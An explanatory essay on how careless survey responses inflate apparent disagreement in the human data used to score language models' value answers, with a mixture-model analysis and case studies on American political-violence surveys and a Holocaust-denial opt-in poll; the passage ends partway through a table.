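# How careless survey answers create false disagreement in the human data used to judge AI values

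## What careless answers are and how they change a distribution

Careless responding means answering a survey question without reading it or thinking about it. These answers enter the data alongside considered ones, and psychologists who build questionnaires have long treated them as a threat to their measurements. Researchers who compare the answers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, with the spread of human answers to questions about politics, religion and morals now also have reason to worry about them. In such a comparison, someone who ticked "often acceptable" without reading the question is counted as holding that view.

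A few careless answers change little on a question where people truly split, but where nearly everyone agrees, they can land on options that almost nobody would sincerely choose and make up a large part of the apparent disagreement. This follows from arithmetic, but there is less evidence that distorted human data leads to distorted model scores. Nobody appears to have published a comparison that scores the same models against the same value survey with and without its careless respondents.

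### Value questions as a yardstick for language models

Questions of value, such as whether euthanasia is acceptable, have no single correct answer, so researchers cannot simply mark a model's answers right or wrong. Instead, they measure how closely the model's spread of answers matches that of a particular human group. *Speak vs. Know* (2026), a paper on language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, gives this usual reasoning. Researchers call the match distributional alignment. The human answer shares against which they score the model are the reference distribution.

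Existing surveys are a cheap source of human data. They record many people's answers to identically worded questions with fixed options, and some include moral questions on which a developer would want to know a model's position. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), for instance, uses the World Values Survey for moral opinions and values, OpinionQA (a collection of American polling questions) for public opinion in the United States, and a 2018 Wellcome survey about science and health. Splitting the answers to its 92 questions by demographic group gives 4,500 human distributions.

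This work is part of pluralistic alignment, which aims for a model to represent the range of views people hold rather than a single view. In a review of 70 works, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates three versions of this goal. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the range of positions that people support on an issue. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population gives it, a definition that goes back to *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that if 70% of people hold an opinion, the model should produce it 70% of the time. Rough frequencies are enough to list the views people hold, as Overton pluralism requires,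 but distributional pluralism depends on the percentages, so an error in the human percentages is an error in the model's target.

### The forms carelessness takes

*Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) defines careless responding as what happens when participants "are not basing their response on the item content". They may be bored, in a hurry, distracted, or keen to get paid. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, 2025) uses the term in its title for the same behaviour, and others call it inattentive or random responding. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* (Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs, 2021) rightly objects to "random", since humans cannot produce truly random sequences and many careless respondents don't try.

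Some careless respondents straight-line, giving the same answer to every item in a block. Some repeat a pattern, such as 1-2-3-4-5 down the page. Others scatter their answers in no visible order, using either the whole scale or only its two endpoints. In a public set of answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire, Welz and Alfons (2023), in *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, found one participant who repeated 5-5-3-3-3 through the first half and then moved among close variants of that pattern until the end. Nobody could detect this from a single item, because each answer is ordinary on its own.

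People can also be careless for only part of a survey. Welz and Alfons built a method that looks for the item at which a person's behaviour changes. A neural network learns the structure of the answers in the whole dataset and tries to reconstruct each person's record from a compressed version of it. A second measure tracks repeating patterns in the person's answers. A statistical test then searches for a point after which the reconstructions get worse or the patterns get longer. On its most lenient setting, the method flagged 856 people in the personality data, 3.8% of the sample, and the change came on average around item 148. A few people instead started carelessly and later began to pay attention. In the arithmetic below, the careless share, ε, is the fraction of answers *to an item* that come from careless responding, so a moral question at the end of a long questionnaire can have a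 higher ε than the same question on the first page, even when the same people answer both.

### Minority views, misreadings and half-formed opinions

A sincere minority view can look exactly like a careless answer, since both can fall on a rare option. Only the sincere person read the question and meant the answer. Alarcon and Lee (2022) warn in *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* that a common outlier measure may flag participants who answer earnestly and happen to be unusual. Pluralistic alignment exists largely for the sake of such people, so deleting every rare answer as noise is as serious a mistake as counting careless answers as real views.

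A person who misreads a question has tried to answer it, unlike a careless respondent. Typically they miss a "not" and give the opposite of their real view, whereas a careless answer is unrelated to the person's view. Ward and Meade's definition of carelessness includes respondents who do not understand an item. The narrower definition used here excludes them, because clearer wording helps a confused reader but not someone who never read the question. Schroeders and colleagues also distinguish carelessness from faking, in which the respondent attends closely to the question to create a false impression.

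Careless answers are hardest to distinguish from the answers of people who have not settled their opinions. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, describe the steps of a full answer as reading the item, retrieving what one knows about oneself, forming a judgment, and translating that judgment onto the scale. People who cut these steps short "satisfice", meaning that they pick something that seems good enough, and at the extreme satisficing becomes careless responding. A respondent who has never thought about embryo research might read a question about it and settle on the middle option. That respondent has considered the question, if only lightly, and the answer accurately reflects the lack of a firm view. The answer might be different next week, which would lower the survey's test–retest reliability (how far the same people give the same answers when asked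 again). Researchers cannot see in the data where a lightly considered judgment ends and a careless answer begins, so any count of careless respondents depends on where they draw the line.

### The mixture model

Suppose that attentive people would choose option *i* with share pᵢ, that careless people choose it with share cᵢ, and that a fraction ε of the answers to the item is careless. The share that the survey records is then

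qᵢ = (1 − ε)·pᵢ + ε·cᵢ

This is called the Huber contamination model. In *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation*, Welz, Mair and Alfons (2024) apply it to pairs of rating-scale items and assume only that the contaminated part makes up less than half of the data. In one of their simulations, the true correlation between two items is 0.5, but when 15% of the answers are contaminated and bunched in one corner of the table, the standard estimate falls to −0.05. Their contaminated part includes misread items as well as careless answers. In the simpler version here, c covers only careless answers, and p covers answers from everyone who considered the question, including dissenters and people who were unsure. Misreadings would need a separate component.

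Now code the options 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write μ and σ² for the mean and variance of the attentive answers, and μ_c and σ_c² for those of the careless ones. The observed mean is a weighted average:

m = (1 − ε)μ + εμ_c

Careless respondents as a group tend to average near the middle of the scale, so they pull the observed mean towards it. Bowling and colleagues give the example of job satisfaction on a seven-point scale. Most workers like their jobs and answer well above 4, but inattentive workers average about 4, so the survey understates how satisfied the workforce is.

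The variance takes one more step. The average of the squared answers is (1 − ε)(σ² + μ²) + ε(σ_c² + μ_c²). Subtract m², and everything that involves the two means collapses into a single squared gap:

observed variance = (1 − ε)σ² + εσ_c² + ε(1 − ε)(μ − μ_c)²

The term (1 − ε)σ² is real disagreement among attentive people, slightly reduced because they are now only part of the sample. The term εσ_c² is the spread of the careless answers around their own average, and it is zero if every careless person ticks the same box. The term ε(1 − ε)(μ − μ_c)² comes from the difference between the two groups' averages. It is present even if each group is unanimous, and it grows with the square of that difference. *Understanding professional development challenges of Chinese public health professionals* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Goldammer and co-workers found that means moved to the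 midpoint and item variances rose, as these formulas lead one to expect.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical survey, respondents say whether it is acceptable to hurt an animal for fun, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Among attentive respondents, 90% choose "never". One answer in ten is careless, and careless answers are spread evenly across the five options.

| Option | Attentive share (p) | Careless share (c) | Observed share (q) |
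|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Never | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 2 Rarely | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.074 |
| 3 Sometimes | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.038 |
| 4 Often | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.029 |
| 5 Always | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.029 |

Apparent dissent, meaning any answer other than "never", rises from 10% to 17%. Nine of those 17 points come from people who meant their answer and eight from people who did not read the question. The share answering "always" rises from a true 1% to 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the people who gave that answer are careless.

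The mean moves from 1.17 to 1.35. The variance rises from 0.36 to 0.83. By the formula, 0.325 of the new variance comes from real disagreement, 0.200 from scatter among the careless answers and 0.301 from the gap between the group averages. So about 60% of the observed variance is there only because one answer in ten is careless. Entropy, a measure of how evenly answers spread over the options, rises from 0.63 to 0.98 bits, where five equally common options would give 2.32. The total variation distance between the attentive and the observed shares (half the sum of the absolute differences, 0 for identical sets and 1 for no overlap) is 0.07.

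A larger sample does not remove the error that careless answers cause; it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. The usual 95% margin of error around 83% is about 2.3 points with 1,000 respondents and about 0.7 with 10,000. Wu and Bodhwani rightly insist that human percentages are estimates, and they list what the uncertainty depends on: effective sample size, weighting, question wording, response order, and the time and context of collection. Their list omits careless answers, and a confidence interval that allows only for sampling error does not account for them either.

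### Agreement between people as a ceiling

The chance that two people drawn at random from the survey gave the same answer is the sum of the squared shares of each answer. In the example, it is 0.81 for the attentive population and 0.70 for the observed data. The observed figure is lower because only 81% of pairs consist of two attentive people, who agree 81% of the time. The other pairs include one careless person (18%) or two (1%), and they agree by chance only 20% of the time.

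Pairwise agreement matters because it sets an agreement ceiling, the highest agreement with human answers that any model could reach given how far humans agree with each other. The ceiling depends on how the model chooses its answers. A model that always gives the most common answer matches 90% of attentive people but only 83% of the people in the data, and no other strategy does better. A model that gives each answer exactly as often as the surveyed population does, as distributional pluralism requires, matches a randomly chosen respondent 70% of the time. The second model agrees with individuals less often because pairwise agreement can never exceed the share of the most common answer. Neither figure shows a fault in the model, but a reader who sees 83% on such an item may well conclude that the model departs from human judgment one time in six, when it gave the best available answer every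 time.

### Why near-consensus items suffer most

Adding the same 10% of uniform answers changes the results less on an item where attentive people divide 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15. The largest share falls from 30% to 29%, the variance rises from 2.04 to 2.05, and pairwise agreement stays at 0.22. The total variation distance between attentive and observed shares is 0.015, about a fifth of the figure for the animal question.

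The mixture formula explains the difference. Each share moves by ε(cᵢ − pᵢ), so the whole distribution moves by ε times its distance from the careless distribution. If careless answers are uniform, they change fairly even opinion only a little and opinion concentrated on one option much more. When that option is at the end of the scale, the attentive mean is also far from the careless mean, so the squared gap in the variance formula is large while the real variance is small. Rare options are distorted most in relative terms, because two percentage points of noise are twice a true share of 1% but only a fifteenth of a true share of 30%. Careless answers can also lower the variance. If half the population chooses 1 and half chooses 5, the variance is 4, and making 10% of answers uniform noise lowers it to 3.8.

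The shape of c matters as much as the size of ε. In Ertuna and colleagues' sample, the careless respondents showed signs of acquiescence, a tendency to agree regardless of the statement. If the careless tenth in the example split evenly between "often" and "always", those two options would together hold 11.8% of answers instead of the true 2%, a far more alarming result than uniform noise would produce. If the careless tenth all ticked "never", perhaps because it was listed first, dissent would fall to 9% and the survey would overstate the consensus. Straight-lining can raise or lower the measured dissent on a single item, depending on which option respondents repeat.

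Models also come closest to people on near-consensus items. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares the recommendations of 25 models with the preferences of human participants in everyday dilemmas. Where the participants split evenly, many models were close to the maximum possible distance from them because the models kept choosing one side. For most models, the distance dropped sharply as human consensus strengthened. A small gap remains on the consensus items, and a modest share of careless answers can produce a small gap on its own. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a concentrated answer distribution may be appropriate when the population agrees, but they recommend checking whether a model keeps some probability on rare but credible answers. That is sensible advice for protecting minorities, but it directs attention to the answer options with the highest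 proportion of careless responses.

### How common careless answers are

Bowling and colleagues estimate that 5% to 15% of survey responses show notable carelessness, and add that far more people may be careless for part of a survey. In a recent classroom study, Ertuna and colleagues gave 1,112 Turkish university students a 36-item attitude scale on paper and included an item that told them to choose "neutral". On that item, 126 students (11.33%) chose something else. The 10% in the worked example is therefore an ordinary figure.

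The count of 126 also illustrates how uncertain these numbers are. A student who ticked boxes at random had a one in five chance of choosing "neutral" and passing the check. If all the careless students had answered at random, it would have taken about 158 of them (14%) to produce 126 failures. The count also misses any student who passed the check and then stopped reading.

Methods for detecting careless answers differ in how many people they flag and in which people they flag. In the personality data that Welz and Alfons re-examined, a test of internal consistency flagged 0.6% of people, a test based on items with opposite meanings flagged 1.3%, their own method flagged up to 3.8%, and a search for long runs of identical answers had already removed 6.5%. The consistency test flagged 140 people and the opposites test flagged 284, but only 11 people were flagged by both. In *Variability and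 stability of autistic traits in the general population*, four indices applied to 3,428 people flagged 55, 128, 83 and 414 of them, and 602 were flagged by at least one. The run-length index alone would have given a rate under 2%, compared with nearly 18% for all four combined. Across the literature, Schroeders and colleagues found estimates from 3.5% to 46%, a range they attribute mostly to differences in what each study counted as careless.

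The recruitment platform also matters. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, a lenient rule that required participants to pass two of three attention checks removed almost nobody on some platforms and between a fifth and a quarter of participants on others. *Practices in Data-Quality Evaluation*, a review of 3,298 psychology articles from 2022 that used online questionnaires, found no data-quality checks in 55% of them.

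Without such a check, the published percentages cannot show how many answers were careless, because different combinations of p, c and ε produce the same q. Suppose careless answers to the animal question are spread evenly across its five options. The smallest observed share is 0.029, so careless people can make up at most five times that, or 14.5% of respondents. Any value from zero to 14.5% fits the observed shares exactly. The share of attentive people who think it is never acceptable to hurt an animal for fun would be 83% at zero and 94% at 14.5%.

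## Support for political violence in American surveys

Most Americans reject political violence, yet support for it in published polls ranges from 8% to 40%. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, ran four preregistered survey experiments to try to explain this range. They attribute the overstatement to vague questions and inattentive respondents. The median of the earlier estimates they collected is 18.5%, compared with 2.9% for their own. Careless answers explain part of that gap, but the paper's figures suggest that changing the question explains more.

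### A scale that turns noise into support

The earlier estimates come from a question by the political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, which asks how much respondents feel their own party is justified in using violence to advance its goals "these days". The options are "not at all", "a little", "a moderate amount", "a lot" and "a great deal", with no neutral option or "don't know". Kalmoe and Mason count every answer except "not at all" as support, so someone who picks an option at random has a four in five chance of being counted as a supporter of violence.

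In the mixture model, this means that careless respondents are recorded as supporting violence with probability 0.8, whatever they think. If 31% of respondents answer at random and nobody supports violence, the survey still finds 0.31 × 0.8 = 24.8% support. Westwood and colleagues chose 31% because that share failed the engagement test in their first study. The error is ε(0.8 − p), where ε is the share of careless respondents and p is the true rate of support, so the survey understates support only if more than 80% of people really favour violence.

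A balanced scale, with two options for, two against and a neutral midpoint, reduces the error. Random answers then count as support 40% of the time, so the same 31% of careless respondents would produce 12.4% apparent support, or less if they mostly chose the midpoint. A yes/no question would produce 15.5%. No closed list of options eliminates the error, because at least one option has to mean support.

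### The four experiments

The respondents were Democrats and Republicans from online panels run by the survey companies Qualtrics (three studies) and YouGov (one study). Westwood and colleagues report 4,904 respondents in total, but the four studies as listed add up to 4,897. They began the first survey two days after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

In studies 1 to 3 of *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2021 draft), each person read a short news story about an attack, reproduced in the appendix. Study 1 used two real events: a man drove a van through the tent of Republican volunteers who were registering voters in Jacksonville, Florida, and a caravan of Republicans near Portland, Oregon, pepper-sprayed Democratic protesters and drove trucks dangerously close to them. Some respondents read versions with the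 politics taken out. Study 2 used an invented story, also with a non-political version, in which an Iowa man shoots a woman at a political meeting in a neighbouring house. The paper calls this crime murder, although in the story the police charge attempted murder and the victim later talks to reporters. Study 3 repeated the political versions on YouGov.

Respondents were then asked which of seven states the event took place in. Those who answered correctly counted as engaged and the rest as disengaged. Three questions followed: whether the attacker was justified or unjustified, whether the respondent supported or opposed his actions (on a balanced five-point scale), and whether he should face criminal charges. Everyone had also answered the Kalmoe–Mason question before reading the story.

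| | Study 1 (vehicle attack) | Study 2 (shooting) | Study 3 (shooting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,002 | 1,023 | 1,863 |
| Failed the engagement test | 31% | 19% | 19% |
| Political attack justified: everyone | 21.1% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Political attack justified: passed test | 12.1% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Political attack justified: failed test | 37.9% | 33.8% | 28.3% |
| Attacker should be charged: passed test | 92.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
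| Attacker should be charged: failed test | 79.9% | 86.8% | 85.5% |
| Kalmoe–Mason question, support: everyone | 32% | 29% | 23% |
| Kalmoe–Mason question, support: passed test | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Kalmoe–Mason question, support: failed test | 55% | 43% | 41% |

Removing the politics made little difference. In study 1, 20.6% called the non-political attack justified, against 21.1% for the political one.

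People who failed the test were three to eight times as likely to call a political attack justified. Between 28% and 38% of them did so, whereas pure guessing on a two-option question would give 50%, so they were not all guessing. If some of the people who failed in study 2 guessed and the others answered like those who passed, guessers would have to make up about 65% of the group to produce the answers on justification, but only about 25% to produce the answers on criminal charges. Westwood and colleagues had predicted something like this. Deciding whether an act is justified takes thought, whereas nearly everyone knows that people who shoot their neighbours get charged. The share of people who answer carelessly can therefore differ even between adjacent questions.

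If the study 3 item were used to judge a language model against the recorded distribution, a model that rated the shooting justified 10.1% of the time would get a perfect score. A model that rated it justified 5.9% of the time would be about four points off, even though it matched the respondents who passed the test.

Study 4 (1,009 people) removed as much ambiguity as possible. Respondents were told that a man named Jon James Fishnick had been convicted of a crime against a member of the opposing party, and they proposed a sentence. The crime was drawn at random from a list that ran from protesting without a permit to murder. The two groups mostly agreed. Among engaged respondents, 2.6% proposed community service for murder, and a majority proposed more than 20 years in prison.

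### Wording or carelessness?

Westwood and colleagues both changed the question and separated out the disengaged respondents, so the sixfold difference in medians combines the two changes. The table's figures for study 3 allow a rough separation. Support on the Kalmoe–Mason question was 23% among all respondents and 19% among those who passed the engagement test. When the question was about the specific shooting, support was 10.1% among all respondents and 5.9% among those who passed. Changing the question alone therefore lowers support by about 13 points, and removing disengaged respondents alone lowers it by four.

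Carelessness looks even less like the main cause in study 2, where 26% of engaged respondents still expressed support on the Kalmoe–Mason question. That is above the 18.5% median of the earlier estimates, so inattention alone cannot have produced that median. The 24.8% example shows how much the scale could inflate support in a bad case. Westwood and colleagues write that it is very close to the inflation in their own studies, but on the Kalmoe–Mason question the disengaged respondents added 11, 3 and 4 points.

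Careless answers have a larger effect when the question is specific. Removing disengaged respondents eliminates about two fifths of the 10.1% who called the shooting in study 3 justified, and more than half of the equivalent group in study 2. The animal-cruelty example showed the same effect.

Asking a more specific question does not necessarily correct an error in the answers to the broad one. "Violence" might bring to mind a broken window, a punch at a rally or a revolution, and a person can read the question carefully and sincerely approve of one of them. Westwood and colleagues are right that averaging such answers gives a number that is hard to interpret. But the low figure for a man who shoots a woman at a meeting comes from a narrower question, and I would not treat it as the true value for the broad one.

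### Bounding what the disengaged think

Dropping the people who failed the test means assuming that their real views resemble everyone else's, which may not be true. Westwood and colleagues therefore also calculated how much support there could be without assuming anything about what disengaged respondents really thought. Readers can follow the derivation in the draft's appendix using the study 3 answers on justification.

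As with the Turkish students' "neutral" item, some disengaged respondents pass by luck, and here one in seven would. Correcting for that, and assuming that engaged respondents always pass, raises the estimated share who were disengaged from the 19% who failed to about 22%.

The next step assumes that disengaged people who passed by luck answer like those who failed, 28.25% of whom called the shooting justified. The disengaged would then account for 0.22 × 28.25, or about 6.3, of the 10.1 percentage points recorded. The remaining 3.8 points would come from engaged people, which means 4.9% of them called the shooting justified.

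The last step replaces the 6.3 points with every possible value. The population figure is 3.8% if no disengaged person would call the shooting justified after proper thought, and 26% if all of them would. This requires no information about their views, but it produces a wide range.

The published upper bound of 6.86% is for support of the shooter's actions among respondents who read about a shooter from their own party. It depends on the assumption by Westwood and colleagues that at most 20% of disengaged respondents truly support the shooting, which is roughly the median of the earlier estimates. Without that cap, the 95% interval runs from 0.94% to 24.95%. The assumption seems fair to me. By interpolation, the upper limit would reach 18.5% only if about 70% of the disengaged were sincere supporters.

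The bound also assumes that engaged people always pass the check. If someone reads the story with care, sincerely approves of the shooting and forgets that it happened in Iowa, the calculation discards a real answer. Three of the same researchers later addressed this problem in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents* (Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood, 2024). They show that excluding people who fail a check can itself bias the results, either because the check makes mistakes or because the people who remain differ from the full sample. Their estimator allows for errors in the check and still puts support for political violence below the published estimates. In a talk on an earlier version of this work, Grimmer (2023) said that survey data on extreme anti-democratic attitudes are consistent with there being effectively no one who holds them, which is the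 low end of the range the data allow.

### How careless answers create correlations

Measurement error usually weakens a correlation because the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in another. Careless answering is an exception, because a person who is careless on one question tends to be careless on the other.

If two unrelated opinions are each held by 5% of attentive people, and 10% of the sample answers yes or no at random on both questions, then 29% of people who say yes to the first question also say yes to the second, compared with 7.5% of those who say no to the first. The correlation is 0.21, and it exists only because many of the people who say yes to each question are careless. If ε is the share of careless respondents, careless answering adds to the covariance ε(1 − ε) times the gap between the careless and attentive averages on the first question times the same gap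 on the second. This term is positive if carelessness pushes both averages in the same direction. It is negative if carelessness pushes them in opposite directions, which can hide a real relationship.

In an example from Westwood and colleagues, a trait raises support for violence from 5% to 15% among engaged people, who are 80% of the sample. Disengaged people report support 80% of the time and, independently, the trait 80% of the time. The measured difference in support between people who report the trait and people who don't is 21.7 points instead of 10.

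They then examined the strongest known predictor of support for violence, an aggressive personality, which they measured in study 2 with a short version of the Buss–Perry questionnaire. The share of engaged respondents fell steeply at high aggression scores. The draft's appendix gives the difference in support between the least and most aggressive respondents under each treatment:

| | Everyone | Passed the engagement test |
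|---|---|---|
| Kalmoe–Mason question | 82 points | 67 points |
| Specific question about the shooting | 43 points | 20 points |

The abstract attributes a fourfold inflation to disengagement, but the two figures that differ by about that much, 82 and 20, also come from different questions. Removing the disengaged respondents reduces the slope by less than a fifth on the Kalmoe–Mason question and by about half on the specific question. Carelessness therefore inflated the relationship by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.1, and the rest of the difference comes from the change of question. Some of the effect of changing the question is unavoidable, because the slope can't be steep when few people give an answer at any level of aggression.

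### Kalmoe and Mason's objection

In July 2022, Kalmoe and Mason replied in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence* that the paper attacks a straw man. They write that their book already includes about two dozen general and specific questions, as well as follow-ups that asked people what they meant by violence. Answers in favour of violence range from 1% for people's own physically aggressive political behaviour to 80% for the American Revolution. They argue that respondents whose answers vary this much with the details of the question can't be inattentive.

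That range rules out a sample made up mostly of noise. It is weaker evidence against a careless minority, who could account for part of a 20% or 30% figure without anyone noticing. The 1% item is better evidence against such a minority. If careless respondents said yes to it half the time, they could make up no more than 2% of the answers. They may have ticked "no" by default, but in the 24.8% example they answer at random.

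Their second argument is that the test depends on an unimportant detail, the name of a state in a passage of about 100 words, and that the paper's own appendix mislabels the states. (In the draft, the Jacksonville story does appear under the heading "Oregon".) They accept that truly inattentive people should be excluded, but argue that aggressive people are more likely both to miss such details and to endorse violence, and that missing a detail does not make the endorsement insincere.

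In *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues respond that they put bounds on the views of disengaged respondents rather than discarding them, and that their findings hold with other attention checks. They cite an independent replication by Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys the health of American democracy, which used a different check and different questions and also found that disengaged respondents raise the estimates. They add that the follow-ups in the book support their own case, because people who endorsed "violence" meant anything from property crime to assault, and some described nothing violent.

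The reply is right about the bounds, but the 20-point aggression slope comes only from people who passed the test, so Kalmoe and Mason's objection to that estimate stands. Random answers to the Buss–Perry items would give a fairly high aggression score compared with attentive people, who mostly score low. Either these random answers or aggressive people skimming the survey would produce the pattern in the data, and the cross-sectional data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

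### What the engagement test measures

Remembering the state where an event took place requires memory as well as attention. In the Qualtrics studies, the respondents classed as disengaged had already passed an instruction check at the start of the survey, and Westwood and colleagues had removed anyone who finished in under a third of the median time. The paper describes the disengaged as people who can follow instructions but are less likely to retain facts. Some of them are therefore careless in the sense used here, but others probably read everything and forgot the state.

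The test is easier with the Iowa story, which names the state in its headline and again in the text. The Oregon story mentions Oregon only once, in the phrase "a Portland, Oregon suburb". This difference may be one reason why 31% failed in study 1 and 19% in study 2, and it is a reason not to read either number as the share of careless people.

Education does not explain much. In study 1, respondents with a high school diploma or a degree were 20 to 29 points more likely to pass than those who had not finished high school, but this pattern did not recur in the other two samples tested in the draft's appendix. Age is a bigger concern. In two of the three samples, each extra year of age raised the chance of passing by 0.7 or 0.8 points, or about 30 points between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old. Younger respondents either paid less attention or remembered less, and that difference would affect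 a comparison between age groups on a rare opinion. Some evidence suggests that effort also matters. In study 3, an incentive raised the pass rate by about six points when the shooter belonged to the respondent's own party, but by only about one point otherwise.

Some bad answers come from people who are paying attention. Study 3 used a question about shark bites to identify trolls, on the reasoning that far more people claim to have been bitten than could have been. About 2.7% of the sample looked like trolls, and a third of them had passed the engagement test. A further 3.6% seemed to be answering to cheer for their party. Removing both groups lowered average support for political violence only from 1.42 to 1.39 on the five-point scale.

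### Surveys since 2025

Estimates of support for political violence remain high in surveys with better sampling. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 8,248 members of a panel that the firm Ipsos recruits by probability sampling from postal addresses. The survey defined violence for respondents as physical force that could cause pain or injury. Even so, 35.6% said it was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political objectives, up from 32.3% a year earlier.

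Wintemute and colleagues, like Westwood and colleagues, worried about people who settle for an easy answer. They left out a neutral midpoint because it encourages people to stop thinking, whereas Westwood and colleagues included one so that people who had already stopped thinking would do little harm by choosing it. Wintemute and colleagues protect their estimates by counting only the top two of four options as support, which excludes "sometimes justified". A random answer to one item then counts as support half the time instead of four times in five.

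Combining the items removes this protection. A person who answers 20 items at random is almost certain to choose one of the top two answers at least once, so nearly every random responder counts as a supporter. Someone who gives the same answer to every item has an even chance of being counted. A longer list also gives sincere people more chances to agree. For the 2024 wave, the published share was 26.2% with 17 objectives and 32.3% with 20. Carelessness still can't account for most of the total. If a tenth of the panel had answered at random, a high rate for this kind of panel, support among the others would be about 28%. Single items give much lower numbers. In 2025, 5.9% agreed strongly or very strongly that "true American patriots" may have to resort to violence to save the country.

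Interviews suggest that many people who endorse political violence in surveys have understood the question differently from the researchers. Ryan Kennedy of Ohio State University used an AI interviewer to ask survey respondents what they had meant. In the first of two preliminary studies, reported in *Support for Violence in the U.S.* (2025), he asked 520 people whether the use of force is justified to remove President Trump from office. About 33% of Democrats agreed, compared with 40% in a May 2025 poll by the Chicago Project on Security and Threats. Of those who agreed, 57% were thinking of legal means such as impeachment. Only 17 people, about 8% of the Democrats, seemed to mean illegal violence in response to what Trump had already done.

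Two weeks later, in a follow-up with the same title, Kennedy asked 502 people whether citizens are ever justified in using violence for political goals. Of these, 14.5% said that it can sometimes be justified, but many of them were thinking of the American Revolution or the French Resistance. Fewer than 3% of the sample said it can be justified and had the United States today in mind. An attention check would not remove these answers, because they are not careless. Similarly, a fifth or more of the engaged respondents in 2021 endorsed "violence" in the abstract, but very few endorsed a particular shooting.

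Kennedy's method also has weaknesses. A language model coded the interviews, though he read them himself as a check. The interview may also change what people think. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (IDEA at Ohio State University, 2025) reports that explaining their reasoning to a chatbot slightly polarised participants. More basically, for these estimates he reinterpreted only the answers of people who had agreed, so his procedure can lower the estimate of support but cannot raise it. Someone who said no to "force" because they pictured an assassination, but who would approve of a violent uprising, is still counted as a "no".

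## Holocaust denial among young adults in an opt-in poll

The violence surveys compared engaged and disengaged people within one sample, but two separate samples answered the same question about Holocaust denial. In December 2023, The Economist and the polling firm YouGov asked 1,500 US adult citizens whether they agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". According to YouGov's *Increasing numbers of Americans say antisemitism is a serious problem*, 7% of the whole sample and 20% of adults under 30 agreed. The Economist's *One in five young Americans thinks the Holocaust is a myth* made news in several countries.

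The respondents came from an opt-in panel, meaning that they had volunteered online, usually for a reward. YouGov pays in points. A short survey earns 500 to 1,000 of them, and 25,000 buy a $15 gift card, as Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* explains. Only 206 of the respondents were under 30, so the headline rested on about 41 people, as Marshall points out in *How many young people deny the Holocaust?*

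Researchers at the Pew Research Center, a nonprofit polling organisation, were suspicious because the poll reported a rare opinion in an age group that had produced strange results in earlier opt-in surveys. In January 2024 they asked 5,140 adults five of the poll's questions, in the same wording and format. These people also answered online, but they could not volunteer, because Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random. This makes the panel a probability sample. In *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), Pew reported that 3% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, the same as in every other age group.

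Opposition to legal abortion among adults under 30 was also lower in the probability survey, at 23% compared with 48% in the opt-in poll. Three other probability surveys from 2023 found between 26% and 28%. Sampling error is too small to explain either gap. With 206 respondents, it is about 5 points either way on the Holocaust question and 7 on the abortion question.

### Nuclear submarines and other implausible answers

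In February 2022, Pew asked people in an opt-in survey, "Are you licensed to operate a class SSGN submarine?" An SSGN is a nuclear submarine, and the true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to zero. Among respondents under 30, 12% said yes. Among those who said they were Hispanic, 24% said yes, compared with 2% of everyone else. Both subgroup figures are rough because the survey had only 569 respondents, according to *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*, a lecture by Kennedy, Pew's head of survey research.

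Stronger evidence comes from 2021, when Pew gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three probability panels, each with about 5,000 people. Sixteen of the questions were yes/no questions about topics such as smoking, high blood pressure and government benefits. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports that 15% of 18- to 29-year-olds in the opt-in samples answered yes to ten or more of them, compared with 1% in the probability panels. Among Hispanic adults, the figures were 19% and 2%.

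Four of the questions asked about food stamps, Social Security, unemployment pay and workers' compensation. Government data show that about 0.1% of adults receive three or four of these in a year, but 15% to 18% of the youngest adults in the opt-in samples claimed to. An opt-in sample might attract unusual people, such as more people on benefits, whose answers would be true but unrepresentative. For that to explain this result, however, recruitment would have to favour people who receive three or four of these benefits more than a hundredfold.

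Pew calls people who give these answers "bogus respondents." The term covers both careless respondents and people who lie on purpose, for example by claiming to be 25 to qualify for a paid survey. The difference does not affect the arithmetic below, because neither group's answers depend on what they think about the Holocaust.

YouGov's own review supports Pew's suspicion. Douglas Rivers, the firm's chief scientist, told Undark that his survey team had relaxed its standards for people under 30 to get enough of them, and that it should have excluded about half of that group. He said YouGov has since tightened its controls.

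### How many careless answers would turn 3% into 20%?

Suppose that Pew's 3% is the true figure for attentive young adults and that careless answers account for the whole gap. Rearranging the mixture formula gives the careless share:

ε = (q − p) / (c − p)

Here q is the recorded 20%, p is 3%, and c is the share of careless people who agree with the statement.

| How careless people answer | c | Careless share needed |
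|---|---|---|
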